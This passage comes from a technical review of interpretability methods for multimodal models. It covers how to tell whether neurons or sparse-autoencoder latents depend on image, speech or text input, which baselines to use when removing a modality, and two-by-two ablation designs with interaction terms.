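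An "unknown" neuron isn't necessarily irrelevant in the sense of the five kinds. A neuron that responds strongly to one image patch and one word of the text would be unknown, because too few tokens pass the thresholds. Unknown neurons also contribute somewhat to accuracy. When Xu and colleagues removed the 14.6% of LLaVA's neurons most likely to be unknown, accuracy on questions about images fell from 65.6% to 58.9%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered it further, to 54.3%.

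Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4o describe the neurons from their top samples and checked how well the descriptions predicted activations on other samples. The correlations were only 0.160 for visual neurons, 0.240 for text neurons and 0.235 for multimodal ones, so what the neurons responded to was still largely unclear even though their classes were known.

### Text and speech in one sequence

The same approach works for sound. Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied CosyVoice3, which reads text and then generates speech as tokens, 25 per second. They trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents at several layers and found the 20 positions where each latent was most active. They labelled a latent "audio" if at least 80% of these positions were speech tokens, "text" if at most 20% were, and "mixed"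 otherwise.

The share of mixed latents peaked at 47.3% in layer 12 and fell to 4.1% in layer 20, where 74.3% of latents were audio. In the last layer, 83.1% were text, but the sequences recorded there were much shorter and contained mainly text tokens, which could explain part of the shift from audio to text. A modality's share of a latent's top positions is hard to interpret without knowing its share of all positions. If 85% of the tokens are speech, a latent that is active at random will usually look like an audio latent.

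Koriagin and colleagues checked the classes by having the model Gemini write a one-sentence label for each latent and then use the label to tell new activating examples from unrelated ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the labels at layer 20 scored 0.921 for text latents, 0.653 for audio latents and 0.558 for mixed ones. Some mixed latents had a clear meaning, such as one that responded to the word "middle" in both writing and speech, and another that responded to stutters in both. But most mixed labels were barely better than guesses, so a typical mixed latent may respond to several unrelated things. Gemini both wrote and scored the labels, so any consistent errors it made would inflate the scores.

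### Neurons that two separate inputs share

A stricter screen presents each modality in its own run and looks for features that respond to the same concept in both. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, applied it to three models that take sound and text. In one run the model heard, for example, an angry voice. In another it read a description such as "The speaker feels angry". For each neuron and each label c, they computed

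distinctiveness(c) = average activation for c − average activation for the other labels

The researchers ranked the neurons separately for sound and for text, and kept those near the top of both lists. A subtraction step removes neurons that are highly active whatever the label, including many that only mark position or format. Matching labels shared more neurons than mismatched ones in all nine cases where the researchers could test the difference. By contrast, the similarity of the models' whole activation vectors hardly distinguished the two.

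They then set growing numbers of these shared neurons to zero. The table gives the number at which accuracy on the matching task began a lasting decline of more than 10%, followed by the number at which accuracy on the other three tasks did:

| Task | Qwen2.5-Omni | DeSTA2.5-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal sounds | 1,745 / 36,014 | 5,973 / 5,973 | 984 / 123,275 |
| Emotion | 1,618 / 71,812 | 10,336 / 26,763 | 5,862 / 180,203 |
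| Speaker's gender | 1,255 / 264,115 | 317 / 93,948 | 74,073 / 251,664 |
| Spoken language | 3,817 / 107,461 | 5,430 / 5,430 | 19,538 / 102,782 |

Performance on the matching task dropped first in ten of the twelve cases. Both exceptions are in DeSTA2.5-Audio, which also receives a written transcript of any speech. The transcript alone could reveal the language, but it doesn't explain the result for animal sounds. The gender result for Audio Flamingo 3 is fragile, since performance on the matching task dropped first in only 39% of resampled test sets.

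Deactivating the same number of the neurons most specific to audio did about as much damage, so the shared neurons are not the only ones that matter for recognition. Lin and colleagues also shifted the shared neurons in a direction computed from text alone. For 42 of 72 labels, this made the model give the target answer to sounds significantly more often than shifting random neurons the same way did. Qwen2.5-Omni reported "happy" for 100% of silent recordings, up from 20% without the shift.

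In *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared two non-text modalities, voices and faces. For each modality, they measured how often every neuron in three models was active for each of five emotions, then took the difference between the neuron's highest and second-highest rates. For each emotion, they selected the 0.5% of neurons that favored it by the largest margins. The voice and face sets overlapped little, but they overlapped more for the same emotion than for different ones.

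Zhao and colleagues warn that such overlap doesn't prove a shared function, because it could come from neurons that only process the answer. They therefore deactivated the neuron sets found with voices while the models processed faces. In Gemma 4, recognition of the matching emotion fell by 18.1 percentage points, while recognition of the other emotions rose by 0.9. In the other two models, recognition of the matching emotion fell by 5.3 and 7.2 points, and recognition of the others fell by less than one. Deactivating the sets found with faces while the models processed voices lowered recognition of the matching emotion by 4.1 to 8.5 points.

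Deactivating a set usually did more harm, up to 25.8 points, in the modality where the researchers had found it, so the sharing is partial. The test deactivated whole sets of neurons, most of them outside the overlap, so it doesn't show which individual neurons serve both modalities.

A sound can't influence a run that doesn't contain it, so separate runs provide good evidence that either modality alone can activate a neuron. But neither study measured the response to a matching pair presented together, so the neurons could be disjunctive or additive.

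### What activation statistics miss

When image and text share a sequence, the position where a feature is active doesn't show which input activated it. Xu and colleagues show a multimodal neuron that is active on the image patches with doughnuts and on the word "doughnuts" in the description. The word comes after the image, and *Line of Sight* suggests that image content has already moved into the text tokens by the middle layers of such a model. The neuron might therefore respond to the word, the picture or both. The sample can't distinguish these cases because its text describes its image. If the picture alone drives the neuron, its dependence is single-modality even though it is classed as multimodal.

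Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, trained their latents on text tokens that can attend to an image. They note that a latent's activity on prompts with images doesn't show whether the image or the text causes it. So they kept the text fixed and changed the image, and average activation fell in all three areas they studied: spatial relations, reading text in images, and safety. The image therefore contributed to the activation, but the text may have contributed too.

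They also replaced questions about spatial relations with neutral prompts such as "Describe how the items are arranged." About 60% of the candidate latents stayed active. The other 40% had depended on the wording, even though they had passed the first screen. The 60% may still depend on the text, because the neutral prompts are still about spatial arrangement.

Conjunctive features cause a more systematic error. Compare a text feature for "the question asks about a colour" with a conjunctive feature for "the object the question asks about is red", in a model that reads the image first:

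| Input | Text feature, image tokens | Text feature, question tokens | Conjunctive feature, image tokens | Conjunctive feature, question tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red car, "What colour is the car?" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue car, "What colour is the car?" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two features have identical profiles on the first input. The conjunctive feature's top samples all resemble this input, so a screen that uses only top samples omits the second input and will classify both features as text features.

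In the usual layout, the image comes before the text, so the causal mask keeps every strictly conjunctive (AND) feature inactive at the image tokens. Under the rules that Xu and colleagues used, such a feature would count as a text neuron, or as unknown if it were active on only one or two tokens. Their multimodal class would therefore exclude AND features. The 14.2% of LLaVA's neurons that they classify as text could include many of them, but we can't tell from the screen how many.

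A feature can also respond to position or format instead of content. Xu and colleagues found a text neuron that was active on the first word of each sentence, whatever the word. A similar feature that marked the start of every segment would be active on the first image token and the first text token, so it would look multimodal without carrying any information about either input.

The results for CosyVoice3 suggest that this isn't rare. At layer 0, before any token has received information from another, 42.6% of the latents were already mixed. These latents can't reflect fusion of text and speech, so they must respond to something that individual text and speech tokens have in common, or to unrelated tokens of both kinds. Koriagin and colleagues take the layer 0 result as a sign that the model is strongly multimodal from the start, and they interpret the mixed latents of the middle layers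 as consistent with fusion. But since mixed latents can occur without fusion, a large share of them in a later layer is weak evidence that the model combines its inputs there.

### When screening is enough

A feature in a dual encoder has only two kinds of response, one to an image alone and one to a text alone. If only images or only texts change its activation, it depends on a single modality. If matching images and texts both activate it, it is disjunctive in the weak sense that applies to these models. If neither changes its activation, it is irrelevant. Screening can separate these cases if the researcher compares responses across different images and across different texts, rather than relying on average activity alone. For latents, the result describes the dictionary as well as the model, because a dictionary can split one concept into separate latents for images and text.

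In a language model that reads image tokens, screening only selects candidates for a causal test. Deactivating every feature separately would be impractical because there are hundreds of thousands of them and each needs its own runs. Batra and colleagues narrowed about 416,000 features in PaliGemma 2 to some 1,400 candidates for spatial relations, and about a million in LLaVA-MORE to 711. They kept a feature only if training on images had changed its direction, it was active on visual inputs and more often on spatial questions, and it stayed active with the neutral prompts. They then removed individual directions to see whether the model's answers changed.

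The filter should match the kind of dependence the researcher is looking for. Requiring activity on both image and text tokens is reasonable in a search for either-or features, but it would discard joint ones. Screening with neutral prompts can also discard a joint feature that needs both a particular question and a particular image. A researcher can estimate how many relevant features were lost by also running the causal test on a random sample of the rejected ones.

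## Removing a modality from the input

Testing whether a feature depends on the image requires running the model without the image. A baseline input has to take the image's place, even if it is only a gap in the sequence, and the choice of baseline also affects the result. The same feature can appear to have an either-or dependence with one baseline and a joint dependence with another.

### What each baseline tests

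| Baseline input | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted tokens | What does the feature do when a user supplies no image or no text? | The rest of the sequence moves, and some models stop working |
| Blank image or empty string | What does the feature do when the input is there but has no content? | A grey rectangle is still a picture |
| Average embedding | How does this input differ from the average one? | The average of many images can be unlike any of them |
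| Random noise matched to the embeddings | Does the feature need real content, or only vectors of the usual size? | Noise lacks the patterns of real inputs |
| Image or text of another example | Does it matter which image or text the model receives? | The replacement may contain the relevant content or contradict the other input |
| Blocked attention | Does information have to pass from one modality's tokens to the other's? | The remaining attention weights change |

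Deleting the image gives the model the same input as when someone types a question without attaching a picture. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) deletes images to check whether models can answer a benchmark's questions from the wording alone. The accuracy of open models collapsed without the images, so the wording was not enough for them.

Deleting the image shifts the text to earlier positions, and some models can't run without one. Molmo-7B-D returned an empty answer to every query without an image, so *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) reports Molmo's results with a uniform grey image and the other models' results with no image. A difference between Molmo and the others could therefore come from the different baselines.

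A blank image keeps the image tokens in place, but it can activate features for flat surfaces or the colour grey. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to fill the empty image slots when LLaVA-1.5 answers text-only questions. The fillers were vectors of zeros, the repeated embedding of a space or line break, random vectors, and all-white or all-black images. Most made little difference compared with no image, but some lowered accuracy.

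The average embedding may be a value that no real image has. For example, if half of all images score +1 on some direction and the other half score −1, the average is 0, which no image scores. Using a real image from another example avoids this problem, but the researcher has to check that it doesn't contain the content in question. The new image can also activate features that respond to a mismatch between image and text, so several different replacements are better than one.

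None of these baselines removes what the model infers from the remaining input. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) describes a test that replaced every image with noise. Models then did much better on ordinary questions than on questions about counterintuitive images, because they could rely on things that usually occur together. A "yellow" feature might likewise respond to "What colour is the banana?" without any image, because the question makes yellow likely. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the text had supplied the colour.

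### Blocking attention

Blocking attention leaves both inputs in place and cuts the connection between them. In an attention step, position i gives position j the weight

wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

where the model computes the scores s from the vectors at the two positions. If the researcher sets sᵢⱼ to minus infinity for every image token j, those weights become zero and position i receives nothing directly from the image. The other weights grow so that they still add up to 1. If the image had 40% of the total weight, each remaining weight grows by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, which can itself disturb the model.

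If a researcher blocks only the answer position from attending to the image, image content may still reach it through the question tokens. To remove the image completely, the researcher has to block every text position after the image, in every layer. In the usual layout, this has the same effect on the text tokens as deleting the image while keeping the text's original position numbers. The main advantage of blocking is that a researcher can also apply it to only a few layers or positions, which helps locate where the modalities combine.

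A cruder method is to switch off whole attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention step. In *Process then Retrieve* (2026), switching off 20 visual heads lowered the share of captions that a judging model rated accurate from 83% to 66%. A head can carry information besides the image, so this test doesn't isolate the connection between the modalities.

### The noise recipe

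Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, needed image-only and text-only runs of 26 models. They used multiple-choice questions and replaced one modality with noise:

1. Collect the embeddings of each modality over the whole dataset. For every dimension, compute the mean μ and the standard deviation σ.
2. To remove the image, replace each of its embeddings with a random vector. Draw every dimension independently from a normal distribution with that dimension's μ and σ. To remove the text, do the same with the text embeddings.
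3. Run the model and score each answer option by its likelihood, adjusted for length. Rescale the scores so that they add up to 1.
4. If the scores added up to less than 0.3 before rescaling, give every option the same probability instead, such as 0.25 for each of four options.

Without step 4, rescaling could turn tiny scores into a confident answer. A researcher studying features needs only the first two steps and can then record activations instead of answers.

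The noise matches the scale of each dimension but not the correlations between dimensions. Suppose two dimensions have the same value in every real image, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A feature that measures their difference is always 0 on real images. On the noise, the difference has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so noise can activate a feature that no real image would. Neighbouring patches also tend to resemble each other in real images but not in the noise. Xiu and colleagues describe their single-modality runs as approximate.

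### Hiding one part at a time

Gapp, Tappeiner and colleagues (2025), in *What are you looking at?*, replace only a small part of the input at once. They studied models that detect diseases or predict relapse from medical images combined with written reports or patient data. Their occlusion method divides an image into patches, a report into words and a table into entries. It hides each part in turn and records how much the output changes. The total change for modality i, averaged over N patients, is

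dᵢ = (1/N) Σₖ Σₗ |p₀ᵏ − pᵢₗᵏ|

where p₀ᵏ is the output for patient k with nothing hidden and pᵢₗᵏ is the output with part l of modality i hidden. If the output has several entries, the formula adds up the changes in all of them. The modality's contribution is its share of the total over all modalities:

mᵢ = dᵢ / (d₁ + d₂ + …)

To keep the altered input realistic, Gapp and colleagues fill a hidden patch with the average pixel value of the same image and a hidden number with its average over the dataset. They encode each yes-or-no entry as a pair of digits, so that (0, 0) can stand for "unknown". On chest X-rays with reports, the image contributed 0.59 and the text 0.41 in a model with one type of image encoder. With another type, the image contributed 0.02 and the text 0.98.

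Small masks keep the input closer to the training data, but they can miss content elsewhere in the image. For three-dimensional scans of head and neck tumours, the masks had to cover an eighth of the volume to hide enough of the tumour. Gapp and colleagues list the choice of mask size and the shift away from normal inputs as limitations.

The method also doesn't measure interaction between modalities, as the paper acknowledges, so the contributions can't identify a feature's kind of dependence. A feature might have an activation of 1 when both inputs have the relevant content. If it is conjunctive, hiding either input drops the activation to 0. If it is additive, with 0.5 from each input, hiding either one drops the activation to 0.5. In both cases, the method assigns each input a contribution of 0.5. If the feature is disjunctive, hiding either input leaves the activation at 1 because the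 other input is enough, so both total changes are zero and the method misses the feature.

### When a feature falls silent because the input is unfamiliar

Artificial baselines may be unlike anything in the model's training data, which is their main fault. A feature can then fail to activate even though the remaining modality contains enough information to activate it. If this happens in both the image-only and the text-only run, the feature activates only when both inputs are present, so it looks conjunctive.

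Vision-language models show some evidence of this problem. Kim and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 answered 39.77% of text-only exam questions correctly, while Vicuna, the language model it was built from, answered 53.87% correctly. So LLaVA without an image doesn't behave just like its original language model. The missing image may not be the only cause, because multimodal training could have made the language model worse at such questions in general. The gap was smaller for Qwen2.5-VL, which scored 81.00% compared with 83.38% for its original language model.

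A sleep-physiology model provides a cleaner comparison. Carter and Tarassenko (2026), in *Hypnos*, trained a model on overnight recordings from up to eight sensor channels, including brain activity, heart activity and breathing. In one version, information could pass between all channels throughout training. In another, they repeatedly divided the channels into random groups and allowed attention only within each group, so the model often had to work with a few channels. They then tested both versions on all eight channels and on restricted inputs, such as a single brain-activity channel:

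| Task | Restricted inputs, ordinary training | Restricted inputs, grouped training | All channels, ordinary training | All channels, grouped training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep stages | 0.659 | 0.676 | 0.792 | 0.797 |
| Brief arousals | 0.864 | 0.874 | 0.900 | 0.901 |
| Pauses in breathing | 0.802 | 0.814 | 0.861 | 0.859 |
| Drops in blood oxygen | 0.769 | 0.798 | 0.830 | 0.831 |

The score for sleep stages measures agreement with experts beyond chance, where 1 is perfect. In the other rows, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

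The restricted inputs contained the same information for both versions, so the difference between the first two columns comes from training. For drops in blood oxygen, grouped training cut the loss from missing channels from 0.061 to 0.033, so nearly half of that loss was avoidable. For sleep stages, the loss fell only from 0.133 to 0.121, which suggests that the missing channels contained information the model needed. Randomly dropping channels during training worked about as well as grouping them. These scores come from simple classifiers applied to the model's embeddings, so they don't show how many features stopped activating.

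In *SPARC*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show that evidence can remain in a model while the features that express it become inactive. They masked 75% of the context around objects in photographs, leaving the objects visible, and gave the images to CLIP. Simple classifiers that predict an object's category from the encoder's patch vectors kept 95.7% to 97.2% of their performance, but latents of a sparse autoencoder trained on the final image embeddings became less active.

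Their explanation concerns readout units, which measure how far the embedding extends in some direction and become active above a threshold θ. Let z be the embedding of the complete image and z′ that of the incomplete one, both of length 1. Mao and colleagues define

G = 1 / (z · z′)

and prove that the incomplete input divides every unit's measurement by G, apart from a shift that differs between units. If that shift is zero, a unit that was above its threshold by Δ falls silent when

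Δ/θ ≤ G − 1

For example, if the two embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.8, G is 1.25. A unit with a threshold of 0.40 and a measurement of 0.46 drops to 0.368 and becomes inactive. Another unit with the same threshold and a measurement of 0.60 drops to 0.48 and stays active. Its measurement falls by 20%, but the part above the threshold falls by 60%, from 0.20 to 0.08. Units that were barely above their threshold are therefore the first to look conjunctive.

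Mao and colleagues removed parts of images given to CLIP, a dual encoder. In one test, CLIP chose between two captions that differed in a single detail. It chose correctly 86.0% of the time with the complete image, 71.0% with much of the image hidden but the detail visible, and 54.5% with the detail erased. These experiments suggest a useful control, which is to hide a large part of the image but leave the relevant detail visible. If a feature stops activating even then, missing evidence can't be the whole explanation. Because the experiments used a dual encoder, they don't show how often a missing modality stops features from activating in a language model that reads image tokens.

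### Why text is harder to remove

A researcher can usually remove the image without changing the task, but removing the text also removes the question the model is supposed to answer.

Xiu and colleagues' recipe replaces all the text with noise, including the question and the answer options. In one of their examples, a four-option question about a car and a window, the image-only run gave each option a probability of 0.25 in all four models shown, which is the value that step 4 assigns when the scores are low. The photograph may well have contained the answer, but the input no longer included the question. The small amounts of image-only information that the study reports should be read with caution for the same reason.

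It therefore helps to treat the task and the evidence in the text as separate inputs. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a Polish vision-language benchmark, describes a test that removes the question but keeps the image and any answer options. The test shows whether a model can pick the right option without the question. A separate run keeps the whole prompt and removes the image.

A test of whether a feature is disjunctive should keep the question fixed while changing the evidence. *MoGround* (2026) includes such a check, in which a model answers the same question from an image, from a caption, and from both. For a "dog" feature, the researcher would add a run in which the image shows no dog and the caption doesn't mention one.

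Researchers can make an even smaller change if they know where the evidence is. *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025) includes a task in which a green square marks an object and the prompt names its owner. The researchers removed the evidence from the text by deleting only the clause about the owner. They removed the visual cue by putting green squares around all the objects, so the squares no longer singled one out. Both changes leave a complete picture and a complete prompt.

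Another question of the same form is a better baseline than an empty string for testing whether a feature depends on the question. For example, to test a feature that represents "the object the question asks about is red", a researcher could keep a photograph of a red car beside a blue house and change the question from "What colour is the car?" to "What colour is the house?" The model still has to name a colour, but the feature should switch off.

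A model may use evidence less well when it comes from a caption than from a picture. Kim and colleagues replaced photographs with detailed descriptions and kept the questions the same. LLaVA's accuracy fell from 88.29% to 72.30%. When they replaced the descriptions with images generated from them, accuracy rose to 84.36%. Lost detail therefore doesn't explain the whole drop, although the image generator may have added plausible details that happened to be right. A feature that responds more weakly to a caption than to a photograph isn't necessarily specific to images.

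### How one feature can change class

Suppose a "dog" feature receives a signal of 1 if a dog appears in the photograph, the caption or both, and a signal of 0 otherwise. The question stays the same throughout. As in the analysis by Mao and colleagues, an unfamiliar baseline divides the signal by G, and the feature has a threshold, here 0.7:

activation = max(0, signal/G − 0.7)

With the original photograph and caption, G is 1. The other values of G in this table are invented, and which baseline disturbs a real model most has to be measured:

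| Baseline | G | Dog in both | Photograph only | Caption only | Neither | Apparent kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph or caption without a dog | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | Disjunctive |
| Average embedding | 1.25 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | Partly conjunctive |
| Matched noise | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Conjunctive |

The feature follows the same rule in every row, and only the baseline differs. With the average embedding as the baseline, the response to both inputs together is larger than the sum of the separate responses, so the feature looks partly conjunctive. With noise as the baseline, it looks like a perfect AND. The mistake is visible in the signal before the threshold, which even with noise is 0.67 when there is a dog in either input and 0 when neither has one.

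Replacing inputs with real photographs and captions can also mislead. If the replacement photographs showed dogs and the replacement captions mentioned them, the feature would have an activation of 0.3 in all four runs and appear to depend on neither modality.

A sensible rule is to choose at least three baselines before looking at the results: deletion or fully blocked attention, matched noise, and several real replacements that lack the relevant content. The researcher should report all four activations and the resulting class for each baseline, and call a feature conjunctive only if the baselines agree. If they disagree, the researcher should state which baseline gave which class, as in "conjunctive with noise, disjunctive with real replacements", because averaging over the baselines would hide the disagreement.

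Each baseline also needs a test on features it shouldn't affect. For example, replacing the image shouldn't change a feature for "the question is in French". If many such features stop activating, the baseline is disrupting the model, and a conjunctive result from it is weak evidence that the feature needs both modalities.

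## Classifying a feature from four runs of the model

With a baseline input for each modality, a researcher can classify a feature from four runs of the model: one with both modalities, one with only the image, one with only the text, and one with neither. This is called a two-by-two design because each modality is either present or absent. The arithmetic is simple, but the result also depends on the thresholds, the scale of measurement and the examples averaged.

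### The two-by-two design

Let f be the feature's activation. The first digit of its index stands for the image and the second for the text, with 1 for the real input and 0 for its baseline:

- f₀₀: neither modality
- f₁₀: image only
- f₀₁: text only
- f₁₁: both

"The text" here means the part of the text that the researcher wants to test. For a "dog" feature, this could be the caption, while the question stays the same in all four runs. The researcher should also record the feature's activation at the same point in each run, such as the start of the answer.

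Three differences describe the feature. The image effect is f₁₀ − f₀₀, and the text effect is f₀₁ − f₀₀. If each modality simply added its own amount, f₁₁ would equal f₀₀ plus both effects. The interaction term is the gap between the real f₁₁ and that prediction:

interaction = f₁₁ − [f₀₀ + (f₁₀ − f₀₀) + (f₀₁ − f₀₀)] = f₁₁ − f₁₀ − f₀₁ + f₀₀

We can also write the interaction as (f₁₁ − f₁₀) − (f₀₁ − f₀₀), which is the text's effect with the image present minus its effect with the image absent. The interaction is positive if the image strengthens the text's effect and negative if the image weakens it. Swapping the two modalities gives the same number.

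| Ideal feature | f₀₀, f₁₀, f₀₁, f₁₁ | Image effect | Text effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive (AND) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Disjunctive (OR) | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Additive | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Single-modality (image) | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusive or (XOR) | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Irrelevance | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An XOR feature responds to either modality alone but not to both together, so it falls outside the five kinds of dependence.

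The interaction alone doesn't identify a feature's kind. It is zero for additive, single-modality and irrelevant features. It is −1 for an OR feature, but also for a feature with activations (0, 1, 0, 0), which responds to the image unless the text suppresses it. It is +1 for a feature with activations (1, 0, 0, 0), which is active only when both inputs are missing. A researcher therefore needs all four values, or the three differences together.

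The run with neither modality is needed to distinguish a disjunctive feature from one that neither input affects. If we compared f₁₁ with f₁₀ + f₀₁ instead, a feature that always has an activation of 1.5 would score 1.5 − 3.0 = −1.5 and look strongly disjunctive.

The causal mask provides a check on the procedure. If the image comes before the text, features at the image tokens can't depend on the text, so f₀₁ must equal f₀₀ and f₁₁ must equal f₁₀. A clear text effect or interaction at those tokens points to an error, such as a comparison between the wrong positions.

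### Three noisy features

Real activations rarely match the ideal patterns exactly. Here are three invented examples:

| Feature | f₀₀ | f₁₀ | f₀₁ | f₁₁ | Image effect | Text effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | +2.8 |
| B | 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.3 | −2.1 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Feature A is conjunctive, because neither input raises it much alone but the two together raise it to 3.0. Feature B is disjunctive, because the text adds 2.3 when the image is absent but only 0.2 when it is present. Feature C is irrelevant, one of the five kinds, because its activation barely changes across the four runs, even though it is quite active.

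To compare features with different scales, a researcher could divide each interaction by the range of the four activations. This gives 2.8/2.9 = 0.97 for A and −2.1/2.7 = −0.78 for B. But for C it gives −0.1/0.1 = −1, the score of a perfect OR. Before dividing, the researcher should check that the range is larger than the noise. A model gives practically the same activation each time it processes the same input, so the noise comes from the choice of examples and baselines. The researcher can measure it by repeating the runs with other replacement images and texts.

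### Why two runs are not enough

A common shortcut is to start with the full input and remove one modality. The effect of removing the image is f₁₁ − f₀₁, and that of removing the text is f₁₁ − f₁₀. For feature B these effects are only 0.4 and 0.2, so, like occlusion, this shortcut misses OR features. The opposite shortcut is to start with neither modality and add one. For feature A, this gives 0.1 for the image and 0.0 for the text, so it misses AND features, which need both modalities.

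The same problem arises when researchers study the parts of a model instead of its inputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a technique that copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. The "clean" prompt produces the behaviour under study and the "corrupted" one doesn't. Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising replaces clean activations with corrupted ones in the clean run to test whether the clean activations are necessary for the behaviour.

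Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with three components, A, B and C, of which only C connects to the output. If C needs both A and B, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough for C, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising A alone has no effect because B still works. In our case, A and B are the two modalities and C is the feature, so noising corresponds to removing a modality and denoising to adding one. Heimersheim and Nanda also suggest the activation of a neuron or a latent as a possible outcome measure.

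Another of their examples comes close to the full two-by-two design. In an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the combination. When the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings as necessary, while denoising identifies only the neuron. To see which component depends on which word, they propose two more corrupted prompts, one replacing only "Nobel" and one replacing only "Peace". With the original two, these give all four combinations.

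The interaction term is exactly the difference between the two shortcuts:

(f₁₁ − f₀₁) − (f₁₀ − f₀₀) = interaction

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove the corresponding result for patching, where the two factors are one component and the rest of the model. They tested it on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They measured the score of the correct name minus the score of the wrong one.

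Denoising one attention head that copies the correct name raised this measure by 2.575, but noising the same head lowered it by only 0.294, so the interaction was −2.281. A researcher who used only noising would have concluded that the head did little. For other heads, which detect that a name is repeated, denoising had almost no effect and noising had a clear effect. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the two methods' rankings of heads had a correlation of only 0.15.

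Vaidvanathan and colleagues also found that interactions of the same sign can come from different mechanisms. The heads that detect repeated names and two heads that push the model towards the wrong name all have positive interactions. Denoising distinguishes the two groups because it has little effect for the first and a harmful effect for the second. Similarly, the separate image and text effects can distinguish multimodal features that have the same interaction.

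### AND and OR terms

The interaction term has a longer history in game theory. In 1963 John Harsanyi defined a quantity, now called the Harsanyi dividend, for what a group of players achieves together beyond the contributions of its smaller groups. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, apply it to neural networks. The players are parts of the input, and a player who is absent corresponds to a part that the researcher has replaced with its baseline. For a set S of inputs, the dividend is

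I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) f(T), summed over all subsets T of S

where |S| is the number of inputs in S and f(T) is the result with only the inputs in T present. If S contains just the image, this is the image effect. If it contains the image and the text, it is f₁₁ − f₁₀ − f₀₁ + f₀₀. The terms add up to the full response:

f₁₁ = f₀₀ + image effect + text effect + interaction

Each dividend is an AND term, because it contributes only if every input in its set is present. An AND feature therefore needs only one term, +1 for the pair, while an OR feature needs three: +1 for the image, +1 for the text and −1 for the pair.

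Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, therefore add OR terms, which contribute if at least one of their inputs is present. Their example is a film review that calls a film "boring and disappointing", where either word is enough to make the review negative. With N for the set of all inputs, the formula for an OR term is

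I_OR(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) f(N without L), summed over all subsets L of S

For the pair of image and text, L is empty, the image, the text or both, which gives

I_OR = −(f₁₁ − f₀₁ − f₁₀ + f₀₀)

This is the interaction with its sign reversed. With two modalities, the pair's AND and OR terms therefore differ only in sign, so they are not independent evidence.

A problem arises if we want to allow a feature to contain both an AND part and an OR part. Let a be the image's own contribution, b the text's own contribution, c the AND part and d the OR part. The four runs give three equations for these four unknowns:

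- image effect = a + d
- text effect = b + d
- interaction = c − d

So the data determine only the difference between the AND part and the OR part. Dividing the response between them requires a further assumption. Li and Zhang choose the most concise description, the one with the smallest total |a| + |b| + |c| + |d|. An ideal AND feature then has c = 1 and an ideal OR feature has d = 1, with all other coefficients zero in each case.

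However, the rule leads to a tie for an additive feature with activations (0, 1, 1, 2). One description has a = 1 and b = 1. Another has c = 1 and d = 1, with an OR part that adds 1 when either input is present and an AND part that adds 1 more when both are present. Both descriptions fit every run exactly and have a total of 2. In practice it is simplest to call such a feature additive, but the four runs don't rule out a mixture of AND and OR.

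The ambiguity is smaller for feature B. The smallest possible total is 2.7, and every description with that total has an OR part between 2.1 and 2.3, so the response is mostly disjunctive under any of them.

### Thresholds

As earlier examples showed, a threshold can make an additive signal look conjunctive. The interaction term measures how strong this effect is. Suppose the image supplies a signal v and the text a signal t, each equal to 1 when the input is present and 0 otherwise, and the feature applies a threshold b to their sum:

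f = ReLU(v + t − b)

A different feature might add the signals and stop at a ceiling of 1:

f = min(1, v + t)

| Feature | f₀₀, f₁₀, f₀₁, f₁₁ | Interaction | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, b = 0 | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0 | Additive |
| ReLU, b = 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | +0.5 | Partly conjunctive |
| ReLU, b = 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | +1 | Conjunctive |
| Ceiling at 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | −1 | Disjunctive |

The underlying sum v + t is the same in every row. If the feature is one of the model's own neurons, the model itself computes the AND in the third row, because later layers receive only what passes the threshold. If the feature is a dictionary latent, the AND may exist only in the dictionary and not in the model.

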